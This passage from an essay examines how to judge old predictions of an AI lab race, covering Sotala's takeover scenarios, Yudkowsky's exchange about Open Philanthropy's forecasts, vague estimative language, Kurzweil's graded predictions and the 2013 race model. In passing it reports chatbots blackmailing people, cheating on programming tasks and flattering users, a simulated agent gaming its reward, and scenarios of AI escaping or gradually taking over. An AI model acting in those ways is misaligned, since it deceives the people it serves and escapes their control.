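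The companies in Sotala's texts are mostly customers that use AI to run their business or cut their wage bill, whereas Gloor was writing about the developers that build and release it. The same incentive may drive both, but a reader in 2018 would have learned more from Sotala about why a bank might hand its decisions to an AI than about why OpenAI might offer one to the public.

| Part of Gloor's scenario | What Sotala's dated texts contain | Match |
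|---|---|---|
| AI tools improve gradually until they are general | Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015); gradual takeover (2018) | Good |
| Companies release them for profit | Profit drives adoption in all three texts, but mainly by users of AI | Partial |
| Release makes boxing beside the point | Confinement "not a sufficient route" (2016), but promising in 2015 | Mixed |
| Regulation is hard to achieve | Discussed at length in 2015 | Good |
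| Safety tests raise an alarm without causing a slowdown | Absent from the posts of 2016 and 2018 | None |
| Labs release general models by default | Missing, as Sotala concedes | None |

### What survives of each claim

Others shared Sotala's view that profit would draw AI into the economy step by step. In their survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several earlier writers who expected machines to take over most jobs because it made economic sense. They credit Ben Goertzel and a co-author with the remark that AGI was unlikely to be regulated over speculative long-term risks. The passage closest to describing a race comes from a writer named Miller, who observed that corporations as well as nations could enter an arms race. Each developer would take more risks, reasoning that somebody else might otherwise take them first.

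Several people had described the commercial core of Gloor's scenario before 2019, some of them before 2015, which counts against the claim that "no one" foresaw the race. Sotala in particular also deserves less credit, since he was partly reporting what others thought.

Gloor's claim is more accurate as a description of what people paid attention to. Sotala complained in 2018 that most discussion of the risk assumed an AI that escapes from its creators. After he cited his chapter in the 2024 exchange, another reader joked that it was Sotala's fault for hiding it in chapter 22 of a book. That reader had bought the book when it came out and read a good part of it, but had never seen the chapter. Sotala's texts also don't meet the standard of a detailed scenario with a non-trivial probability attached, because none of them gives a probability.

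The "something like this" part of Sotala's claim holds up, supported by two independent kinds of dating. The dated records support "always" back to 2014, or to 2013 if the technical report has the same passages. "Default" is doubtful because, on the scale of five strengths set out earlier, he had analysed the possibility but had not publicly called it likely.

### Two thousand guesses

In the exchange, the search for someone who had described the event in advance began after it had happened. Such a search nearly always succeeds if enough people wrote enough different things.

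Suppose 200 writers with no special insight each make ten guesses about the future of AI, and each guess independently has a 5 per cent chance of coming true. About 100 of the 2,000 guesses will be right. About 80 writers will have at least one success, about 17 will have at least two, and about two will have three or more. A writer picked in advance has just over a 1 per cent chance of getting three or more right, but the chance that at least one of the 200 will do so is about 90 per cent.

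Now suppose that five of the 200 do have insight, and that 20 per cent of their guesses come true. On average, 1.6 of them will get three or more right, along with 2.2 of the other 195. So fewer than half of the best records belong to people with insight, and nobody can tell which ones from the successes alone.

A checker can correct for this by counting the failures too, then testing the same writers on something else. Over their next ten guesses, lucky writers will average 0.5 correct guesses and insightful writers will average 2. Real writers also copy one another, which makes the numbers less clear-cut. If 50 people repeat one popular guess and it comes true, all 50 look prescient because of a single idea.

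One author can produce the same effect by listing enough possibilities. The 2018 summary contains a table from which a reader can assemble scenarios by choosing among two levels of strategic advantage, nine sources of capability, nine routes to autonomy, and either one AI or several. That makes 324 combinations, without counting the options for how capable an AI must be before it turns on people. Many make little sense, but the table covers so much that including what happened deserves hardly any credit. Sotala deserves more credit for the gradual takeover, because it is one of only four scenarios he chose to write out.

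### Asking readers to prove you wrong

Published texts contain only what their writers chose to make public. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried a different approach in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), which asked insiders for evidence against a claim he had been making in private. The claim was that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder that has paid for much AI safety research, and the effective altruists of Oxford had expected AGI too late and underestimated the danger. By his account, Open Philanthropy's typical view was a median of 30 years or more until AGI and a less than 10 per cent chance of ruin. He published the claim because he felt guilty about repeating it without giving its targets a chance to reply.

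He followed several of the steps above. He set the release of ChatGPT as a cut-off date and stated in advance that he would change his mind only if shown evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Internal debate and forum posts by mid-level staff would not count. He had already used language models to search for evidence, and now wanted information that only insiders had.

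His first step was weaker because he asked for dissent in the "correct" direction, which assumed that his own view was right. In the replies, Owen Cotton-Barratt remarked that the supposed fact check involved a lot of judgement. Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody could yet call the forecasts bad, because neither AGI nor the ruin had arrived. A third, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that the best-known estimate, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, forecast "transformative" AI rather than AGI. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

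The replies brought out several records that an outsider would have had trouble finding or interpreting:

- A post from 2016 by Holden Karnofsky, who was then running the organisation. He had written that he gave transformative AI more than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and that this was important to how highly he ranked the cause. The post ties a belief to a decision about money.
- A spreadsheet from December 2021. Open Philanthropy's report on how fast AI might take off appeared two months after ChatGPT, which could look like a late conversion. In the LessWrong thread, someone who had helped build the model testified that its basic argument was already in that spreadsheet.
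- A statement by Karnofsky that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 or above 90 per cent. One reader dismissed it because the post was from December 2022. It turned out to be a quotation from a post of August 2022, before the cut-off date.
- The results of an exercise in 2017, in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew curves of when they expected AGI. Toby Ord, who ran it, still had the curves. The median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 three times, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

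The last item is the strongest evidence against any part of Yudkowsky's account, since six of the eight expected AGI within 18 years. Earlier in the thread, William MacAskill had remembered Ord's 2017 median as 15 years, but Ord checked the curves and found it was 2034, or 17 years. The difference is small and may only be rounding, but without the curves the error would have gone uncorrected.

One commenter with some inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy's thinking agreed that a median of 30 years and a 10 per cent risk fairly summarised its views around 2020. But he doubted that these estimates had much effect on research grants, because funders want to prepare for an early arrival even if they think it unlikely. Karnofsky conceded that he now expected transformative AI far sooner than he had in 2021. A charge of poor foresight requires a comparison with contemporaries, and he said he knew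 of very few people who had been as specific at the time and looked more correct in hindsight.

Little of this persuaded Yudkowsky. He answered that a cautious funder can do harm by making a danger look remote, even if it pays for some preparation. The commenter who had cited the 2016 post then asked whether his evidence was relevant to the claim Yudkowsky had asked people to contradict. A request for counter-evidence works better when someone other than the person asking judges the evidence.

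Checking the records exposed errors on all sides. Someone challenged Yudkowsky's figure for an old forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. Another participant had assumed that Open Philanthropy did not fund a set of AI forecasts commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, because a search of its public grants database found no payment for them. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had paid for the forecasts, probably by sending the money directly to the forecasting company, so the missing entry was not evidence that it hadn't funded them.

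### Lost comments and private talks

One commenter in the thread remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it regarded as senior advisers. The hosts wanted to take seriously the possibility that AGI would come soon, but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter could not name the hosts or give details, so nobody else can check the story.

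Another participant wished that people would more often publish hashes of beliefs they cannot share. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one letter of the text changes the string, and nobody can recover the text from the string if the author added random characters to the text to prevent guessing. Somebody who posted a hash in 2018 could reveal the text in 2026 and prove that they had not altered it. But they could also post twenty hashes and reveal only the prediction that came true, so the method works only if the author numbers the hashes and promises to reveal the text behind each one.

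Gaps in the record can make a group look more or less far-sighted than it was. Suppose that 100 people privately discussed the future of AI before 2022, and that 30 of them expected a race. Afterwards, half of those 30 mention their prediction, but only one in ten of the other 70 do. A listener hears 15 correct predictions and seven wrong ones, and concludes that about two thirds of the group expected a race. Now suppose that the listener relies on what people published at the time, and that most of the 30 kept quiet for fear of encouraging a race. If three of them published their view and 35 of the other 70 did, the listener would conclude that only about 8 per cent of the group expected one.

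Lost comments cause the same problem. Sotala's may have been a clear early statement that he now gets no credit for. But the platforms where it was lost also hold forgotten comments by people who laughed at the idea, and those people have little reason to look for them.

A failed search counts more against a claim when the search was more likely to succeed. If Sotala's comment exists and a search had only a 20 per cent chance of finding it, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which barely weakens his claim. A reader also searched Yudkowsky's writings for an early verdict on Anthropic's policy and did not find it, though such a statement should be on a searchable forum. If that search had a 90 per cent chance of success, the ratio is 0.1, and the main remaining evidence is the witness who remembered hearing him say it.

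## When is an old prediction too vague to count?

A text can be genuine, clearly dated before November 2022 and about AI labs, and still be weak evidence of foresight because almost any outcome would have fit it. Take the invented sentence "Competition may lead some developers to cut corners." It looks prescient after the events of 2023 to 2026, but it could also have looked prescient if the large labs had agreed on a minimum testing period and kept to it. Some start-up would still have released a chatbot with hardly any testing, and an admirer of the author could have pointed to that. "Some developers" covers any company at all, and "cut corners" covers anything from a skipped test to a hurried announcement. Because of the word "may", the prediction would not have been wrong even if every company had behaved perfectly.

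### How likely is "possible"?

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem after a US estimate concluded in March 1951 that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planner, who, like his staff, had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

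Kent and a colleague drew up a table that gave each phrase a number. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75 and "probably not" about 30, each with a margin on either side. They kept "possible" for events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and they didn't want anyone to attach an adjective to it. Kent lists "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as synonyms of "possible", and notes that any of ten horses in a race may win, even one with three legs.

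Kent also noticed that in ordinary speech "possible" often means "rather unlikely", and that people then add "serious" or "distinct" to make it sound more likely. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, liked such phrases and thought his numbers gave language a false precision. Kent thought the phrases allowed a writer to "say something without saying it", but his campaign for fixed meanings failed.

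Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions. So a writer who called a race between labs probable deserves much more credit than one who wrote that a race could happen.

### What a fulfilled prediction tells someone who missed the news

A likelihood ratio can measure how much a prediction is worth. A sailor who has had no news since 2022 might think it equally likely that the labs raced or held back. If a friend tells her only that an old prediction has come true, the ratio measures how far she should change her mind.

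Suppose readers would judge the prediction about cutting corners fulfilled with probability 0.95 if the labs raced and 0.85 if they held back. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12. Someone who started with even odds that the labs raced should therefore raise her estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent when she learns that readers judged the prediction fulfilled.

Suppose the friend reports that a different invented prediction came true: "By the end of 2025, Google and Microsoft will each spend at least three times as much on AI per year as in 2021, and each will tell investors that it cannot let the other get ahead." Assume readers would judge this fulfilled with probability 0.60 if the labs raced and 0.05 if they held back. The ratio is 12, so the sailor's probability that the labs raced should rise from 50 to 92 per cent.

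The second author took a much bigger risk of being wrong. Even if labs race, the prediction has a 40 per cent chance of failing, perhaps because spending only doubles. If the chance of a race is 50 per cent, the prediction has about a 33 per cent chance of coming true, compared with 90 per cent for the vague one. A writer who mainly wants to avoid being wrong will therefore prefer words like "may" and "some".

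A vague sentence is also poor evidence of what its author expected. People who thought the labs would hold back might have written it too, as a routine caution. If half of the writers who expected a race wrote something like it, and so did 40 per cent of those who did not, finding the sentence would raise a 50 per cent chance that its author expected a race to only 56 per cent.

All these probabilities are guesses, and an admirer of the author may guess differently from a critic. Having to supply two numbers still helps, because anyone who wants to credit an old sentence must then say how they would have read it if the labs had behaved well, which they might otherwise never consider.

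### What an inflated memory gains

When a forecast gives a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was. The score is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose a person gave a race between labs a 60 per cent chance and the race happened. The gap between the forecast and the outcome is 0.4, and squaring it gives a score of 0.16, somewhat better than tossing a coin. If they later remember having said 90 per cent, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the score to 0.01, which looks almost perfect. Even a smaller shift from 60 to 76 per cent, like the one in the study of Nixon's trips, would improve the score to about 0.06.

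People who remember their forecast as more confident than it was also take credit for a risk they never took. If the labs had held back, a real forecast of 90 per cent would have scored 0.81, much worse than the 0.36 for a forecast of 60 per cent.

Vague wording produces the same gain even when people remember their predictions correctly. The attack on Yugoslavia never came. The member of Kent's board who had 20 per cent in mind would score 0.04, the one who had 80 per cent in mind would score 0.64, and Kent himself would score 0.42. All of them had approved the same sentence, and if nobody had asked for their numbers, each could have said afterwards that "serious possibility" meant whatever probability suited the outcome.

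### What makes a prediction specific

| Element | Too vague | Specific enough to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Some developers | Google and Microsoft |
| Behaviour | Cut corners | Shorten the safety review of a new model |
| Date | In the coming years | By the end of 2025 |
| Threshold | Significantly | By at least half, compared with 2021 |
| What it rules out | Nothing | Either company keeping its review at the 2021 length |

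The last row matters most, because a prediction can be detailed and still rule out very little. "Google will hold a conference for developers in 2024" names an actor, an activity and a year, but Google would probably hold one whether or not the labs were racing, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Heavy spending is also weak evidence of a race, because it is common in any new industry. The invented prediction about Google and Microsoft therefore also required them to give a competitive motive.

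Forecasters can make it harder to be vague by putting dates on their predictions and grading them in public. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, with dates as late as 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) began marking them publicly, and he planned to do so every year. He was grading his own work, which invites leniency, but readers could look up his original deadlines, so he could not quietly change them.

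### Grading Kurzweil

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he later reviewed 108 of them and rated 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 essentially correct, which together make up 94 per cent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with the ratings he had seen, so he organised his own. He divided the book's forecasts into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). Nine people who answered his call gave "true" or "weakly true" in 42 per cent of their assessments and "false" or "weakly false" in 46 per cent. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were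 30 and 57 per cent. In both groups, slightly more than a tenth of the answers were "cannot decide".

Kurzweil's predictions did very well, moderately or rather badly, depending on who marked them. Part of the gap comes from counting, since Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text differently. Readers of Armstrong's post suggested further causes. Kurzweil wrote about the future in the present tense, and by "is" he might have meant always, usually, or in at least one place. He also seemed to use "computer" more loosely than most people do, counting each processor in a machine separately. He had forecast that solar power would reach a tipping point around 2010, and one reader thought it unfair to call this wrong over a delay of two or three years.

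Dividing a text into separate predictions can also inflate its author's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the only daring part of his forecast had failed. Another reader pointed out that somebody could make a thousand predictions about the speed of computers in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together.

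Armstrong told his graders to ignore how easy a prediction was, so "Computers will get faster" counts as true under the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He had good reason, because predictions often look trivial only in hindsight. But the rule favours cautious writers over bold ones. The instructions for a later round, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, illustrate this with an invented forecast of a major pandemic that shuts down economies. Graders should mark it false or weakly false if it gives the year as 2018, but true or weakly true if it says "around 2018".

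To measure foresight, a grader has to ask how surprising a prediction was when it was made. Armstrong argued that even 30 per cent accuracy was far better than chance, since these were not yes-or-no questions. A reader asked what the chance rate was and how anyone could calculate it, but nobody gave a satisfactory answer. One reader proposed asking Kurzweil for new predictions about 2023 and having non-experts immediately record which ones they agreed with, to allow a comparison ten years later. It is too late to do this for old predictions of a race between AI labs, so a grader can only compare them with what contemporaries wrote.

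Armstrong returned to the subject in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), written with ÓhÉigeartaigh and Kaj Sotala, whose own predictions the previous section examined. The paper offers tools for judging forecasts about AI and tries them on five cases, including Kurzweil's book and Omohundro's paper on "AI drives".

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The most prominent recent dispute about vagueness in AI forecasts concerns the prediction that AI will kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop goals alien to ours and will destroy humanity once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no observation available today could count against this theory. Both sides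 have a stake in the answer, since Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, and Yudkowsky and Soares's institute depends on donors who fear AI.

Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory predicting a murderous superintelligence also make predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it before one exists. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had written about AI for years before language models arrived, did not foresee them, or foresee that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly. According to Barnett and colleagues, the pair then maintained that their theories had been compatible with the new evidence all along. The essay treats the result as the same whether the pair were reinterpreting their earlier claims or the claims had always been vague enough to fit anything. The difference matters to someone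 checking old predictions, because finding the original dated text can expose a reinterpretation but does not help if the claim was always vague.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the LessWrong user S.K. answers that essay almost paragraph by paragraph. One of the essay's arguments is that millions of people use AI every day and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill us. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without humans, so it would gain nothing by trying. This is a fair answer, because a theory about powerful systems need not predict that weak ones will attempt a takeover. But it also means that the good behaviour of today's models can't support the theory. S.K.'s only comment on the charge that the pair adjusted their story afterwards is that nobody knows a goal that would be safe to give an AI, which may be true but doesn't address the charge.

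A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended arguments that rest on logic rather than experiments, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and critics dismiss early laboratory examples as artificial. Another reader thought the essay had attacked a weak version of the case, since an AI could be dangerous if its goals differed from ours without being alien. A third objected that the second reader's argument was new and that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject it. This objection matters when judging predictions, because an author who revises a theory after seeing the evidence may well have improved it, but cannot claim to have predicted that evidence.

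Both sides also cite the same observations as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which chatbots blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler, and consider them signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues call all of these behaviours distinctly human. S.K. counters that OpenAI's GPT-4o kept writing about spirals, which is harder to describe as a human vice. If either theory can explain most of the list this easily, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the list should not change anyone's view much.

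A defender of the book could add that the optimist's theory is no more testable than the pessimist's. If both expect the same things until an AI becomes able to take over, no earlier observation can refute either of them. I think that's right, and it means that an unfalsifiable theory isn't necessarily false. But this defence helps only pessimists who are not too confident of catastrophe. If no observation so far favours pessimism over optimism, people who are nearly certain of catastrophe can only have got their confidence from the argument itself.

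Two readers tried to avoid the problem of vagueness with a bet. The pessimist suggested taking the money first, since winnings would be no use after a catastrophe. The optimist would pay $1,000 now, and at the end of 2034 the pessimist would repay twice that amount, adjusted for stock market growth, if the world was still going on as before. They had not settled the terms when the exchange ended, but the proposal at least set a date on which one of them would have to concede.

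A commenter in the discussion objected to praising Yudkowsky's institute for predicting how today's AI systems misbehave, because researchers had seen such behaviour much earlier. In 1998 a team trained a simulated cyclist with rewards for riding towards a target but no penalty for riding away, and the program learned to collect rewards by going round in circles. Somebody who predicts what specialists already know may be well informed but is not unusually far-sighted, and the same applies to a writer who said in 2015 that companies compete.

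### Predictions without a date

Requiring a date may seem unfair to people who argue from the structure of a situation. A physicist can't say exactly when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but can be practically certain it will happen within an hour. Similarly, an author might not know which lab will break ranks, or in which year, but still have a sound argument that general restraint can't last.

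For AI labs, the argument is that several companies can build the technology, and each gains if it moves ahead while the others wait and loses if it waits while another moves. Nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back, so restraint lasts only as long as every company chooses to wait. Once one company moves ahead, the rest are under pressure to do the same.

Suppose there are five such labs, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of giving in each year. The chance that all five hold out is 59 per cent for one year, 35 per cent for two and 4 per cent for six. Somebody who believes this can rule out lasting restraint without naming a year. A sceptic who thinks the pressure is weak, and puts each lab's yearly chance at 1 per cent, would give all five a 74 per cent chance of holding out for six years.

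These views differ enough to test. Suppose we start with even odds between them. If one lab gives in within two years, the first view had given that a 65 per cent chance and the second just under 10, a ratio of nearly 7, so the probability of strong pressure rises to 87 per cent. If all five hold out for six years, the probability that the first view is right falls to about 5 per cent. Real labs are not independent, because they watch and imitate one another, but the example shows that a structural prediction doesn't need a date if it comes with a rate or a longest plausible wait. Without either, a prediction that something will happen "sooner or later" can never be shown to be wrong.

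The author must also state beforehand the conditions under which the prediction applies. Otherwise, if the labs hold back, the author can say afterwards that there were too few rivals or that the prize was too small. The word "incentives" is also flexible. Before ChatGPT, fear of lawsuits and damage to its name gave Google an incentive to keep its chatbots private. Afterwards, fear of losing customers gave it an incentive to release one. An author who can cite the first fear when a company waits and the second when it hurries can explain whatever the company does without having predicted it. To earn credit, the author must say in advance which fear will be stronger and name something that would then be very unlikely, such as a leading lab keeping a burdensome promise for five years while a rival without one overtakes it.

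Other tests compare one situation with another and don't require a date. If competition drives the labs, they should hurry more when the gap between them narrows, and slow down when a government can enforce a common rule. If a lab hurries just as much when it is far ahead of every rival, something other than competition is driving it.

Ruben Bloom's remembered prediction about "any and perhaps all commitments" is structural in this sense, since it gives a cause and a type of behaviour but no date. How much credit it deserves depends on the word "any". If Bloom meant that at least one lab would weaken at least one promise, he predicted something that happens in most industries. If he meant that no promise could withstand the pressure, he ruled out many outcomes, and Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 is only one of the many cases that would have to support his prediction.

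## What did published writings before 2023 say about racing?

One of the first detailed accounts of an AI race describes a race between governments. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong published a long summary of it in 2011. Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute, the research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Armstrong went on to organise the grading of Kurzweil's predictions.

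Shulman and Armstrong's argument begins with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to design its own successors and progress speeds up sharply. A country that reached this point a few months before its rivals might soon be many generations of technology ahead, far enough to disarm even a nuclear power safely. They suggested that a state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain such a lead. Countries have had leads of this length before, since the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964.

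An accident with such a system would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each state would have reason to take more risk than is good for the world. Shulman and Armstrong added that the states most optimistic or careless about the danger would be more likely to take the lead.

They analysed a race in detail but did not say that one was likely. They wrote that a race "may" be winner-take-all and that a state "might" start a project, and they left open whether governments would take AI seriously. They also argued that states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because an AI accident could harm every country. But compliance would be harder to check, because a bomb requires rare radioactive materials, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers.

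In a comment under the summary, a reader asked whether a corporate arms race deserved attention too, mentioning IBM's Blue Brain project and joking that "big blue" might destroy humanity. Companies were the kind of racer that mattered after 2022, but the reader only asked whether people should study a corporate race, and IBM did not lead the rush to release chatbots.

### Earlier versions of the idea

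Yudkowsky had already worried that a careless developer might finish before a careful one. He discussed this in Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter on AI in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a draft of which, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August 2006. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and that the first AI to pass some threshold might then determine everyone's future. In that case, somebody had to build a safe AI before anyone else built one to a lower standard.

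This gives two conditions for a race: a large prize for finishing first and a rival with lower standards. But much of the chapter is about developers who do not understand their own systems and wrongly believe they are friendly. These developers could cause a catastrophe even without competitors. Yudkowsky doubted that restraint would work, because stopping a dangerous technology tends to require everyone's cooperation, which he considered impossible to get. He did not say when restraint would fail or which developers would abandon it.

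By 2009, writers had formed recognisable camps over whether competition would defeat attempts to restrain AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described a dispute between authors who wanted regulation to slow AI down and others who replied that it would fail because jurisdictions compete. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) recommended research on avoiding an AI "arms race" that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win.

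Yudkowsky and colleagues also wrote that it was not their job to predict whether AI would go well or badly, since nobody would have a reason to intervene if the outcome were already fixed. Their warning was meant to change the outcome. A doctor who warns a patient about smoking may expect the patient to quit, or may have given up hope but feel obliged to say it anyway. Similarly, readers can't tell from a warning about a race alone whether the writer expected the race to happen.

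### How the 2013 race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and otherwise a disaster.

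A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by dropping precautions.

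Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 0.5, both starting with complete safety.

1. One team lowers its safety level by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01 divided by µ, which is 0.02.
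2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, which is 1 at this point. The expected gain is therefore 0.02.
3. The team had a 1 in 2 chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster. The expected cost is 0.005, so the cut pays.
4. The other team reasons in the same way and cuts too, which gives both a reason to cut again.
5. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.25 a further cut of 0.01 gains 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, which only equals the cost. Neither team gains by changing its safety level further.

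For n teams, this balance is at s = µ/(en) if µ is less than en. The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). With e = 1 and µ = 0.5, that probability is 0.75 for two teams and 0.90 for five. If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

The race leaves both teams worse off. If two teams with e = 1 both stayed completely safe, each would have an even chance of success, worth 0.5. After they cut safety, each still wins half the time, but only a quarter of the wins are successes, so the race is worth 0.125 to each.

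Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to be careless enough to discourage the team in second place. Suppose it leads by 0.1 and e is 0.5. If its safety level is 0.2, the second team can overtake it only by going down to 0.1. Winning would then be worth 0.1 to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, also 0.1, so it has no reason to try. A closer rival would force the leader to take fewer precautions. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 0.5:

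| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Every team's capability | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Knowledge makes disaster more likely in every column, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. More recent work complicates this result. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the 2013 model is static. In their own model, two firms can end a race if each instantly sees the other stop, although at middling levels of trust faster detection may at first tempt each to wait for the other. Timing also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms facing a middling risk can keep to a slower pace if they release new models promptly enough for each to see what the other has built.

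In the last column of the table, which matters most for judging foresight, two teams that dislike each other only a little and know nothing about capabilities take full precautions. The model can therefore describe reckless or careful labs, and nothing in it indicates which the real labs would be. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate e or µ for any actual developer.

The race itself is also an assumption of the model. Every team is trying to build AI, and none can stay out, wait or sign an agreement. The model describes what happens if teams race, so it isn't proof that its authors expected the labs' behaviour after 2022.

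The authors claimed that if a race lasted for some time, each team would lower its precautions slightly, again and again, until nobody gained by going further. Labs that were clearly racing but kept their precautions steady for years could be evidence against this. But the model leaves out some reasons for caution, such as the risk of losing customers after an accident caused by a company's product. Adding enough of these reasons to the model could make full precautions the best choice even for fierce rivals.

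### Countries or companies?

*Racing to the Precipice* calls the racers "teams", which could be companies, universities or armies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes an AI race between a handful of companies from one between two superpowers. Early writers who specified who was racing mostly meant countries.

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who wrote for a research group concerned with preventing suffering, thought it unlikely that powerful countries would let private AI research go on indefinitely. He wrote that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, unless it was already secretly ahead of them. He called a race between the United States and China "one reasonable possibility" and thought that arms races encourage people to skimp on safety.

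Tomasik mentions companies when he considers whether writers should discuss arms races at all. A friend had warned him that governments might take the idea seriously and start racing sooner. Tomasik replied that a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West race" among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. He considered a future of government control likely and brought up the private race only for comparison, though it sounds much like the years after 2022.

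Tomasik's document is dated December 2013, but Tomasik last updated it in February 2016, and it cites articles from 2016. The earlier forum version, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, has "Google or Goldman Sachs" where the later one has "Google or Facebook", so quoting the later version would wrongly credit Tomasik with naming Facebook in 2013.

Tomasik quotes a footnote by the philosopher David Chalmers that comes closer to a forecast. In 2010 Chalmers described a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Chalmers cautiously concluded, without giving a date, that "one might even expect an AI arms race at some point", once people had understood the possible consequences of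 an intelligence explosion. He had in mind a race between the United States and countries such as China.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written mostly in 2014, Tomasik estimated about a 75 per cent chance that humans would build human-level AI within roughly 300 years, barring major disasters. Without giving a probability for a race, he wrote that AI might turn out like nuclear weapons, which everyone fears but countries cannot stop because of arms-race dynamics.

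In *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, Bostrom wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the other project does not exist. The dynamic gets worse when the race is close, when there are many competitors or when they have very different aims. He also worried that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that they would not share advances in capability either, which would slow everyone down, so the overall effect on safety was unclear.

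Companies feature more prominently in two texts discussed earlier. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey includes Miller's remark about corporations, and Sotala forecast in a 2016 blog post that competitive pressure would fall mainly on businesses that use AI.

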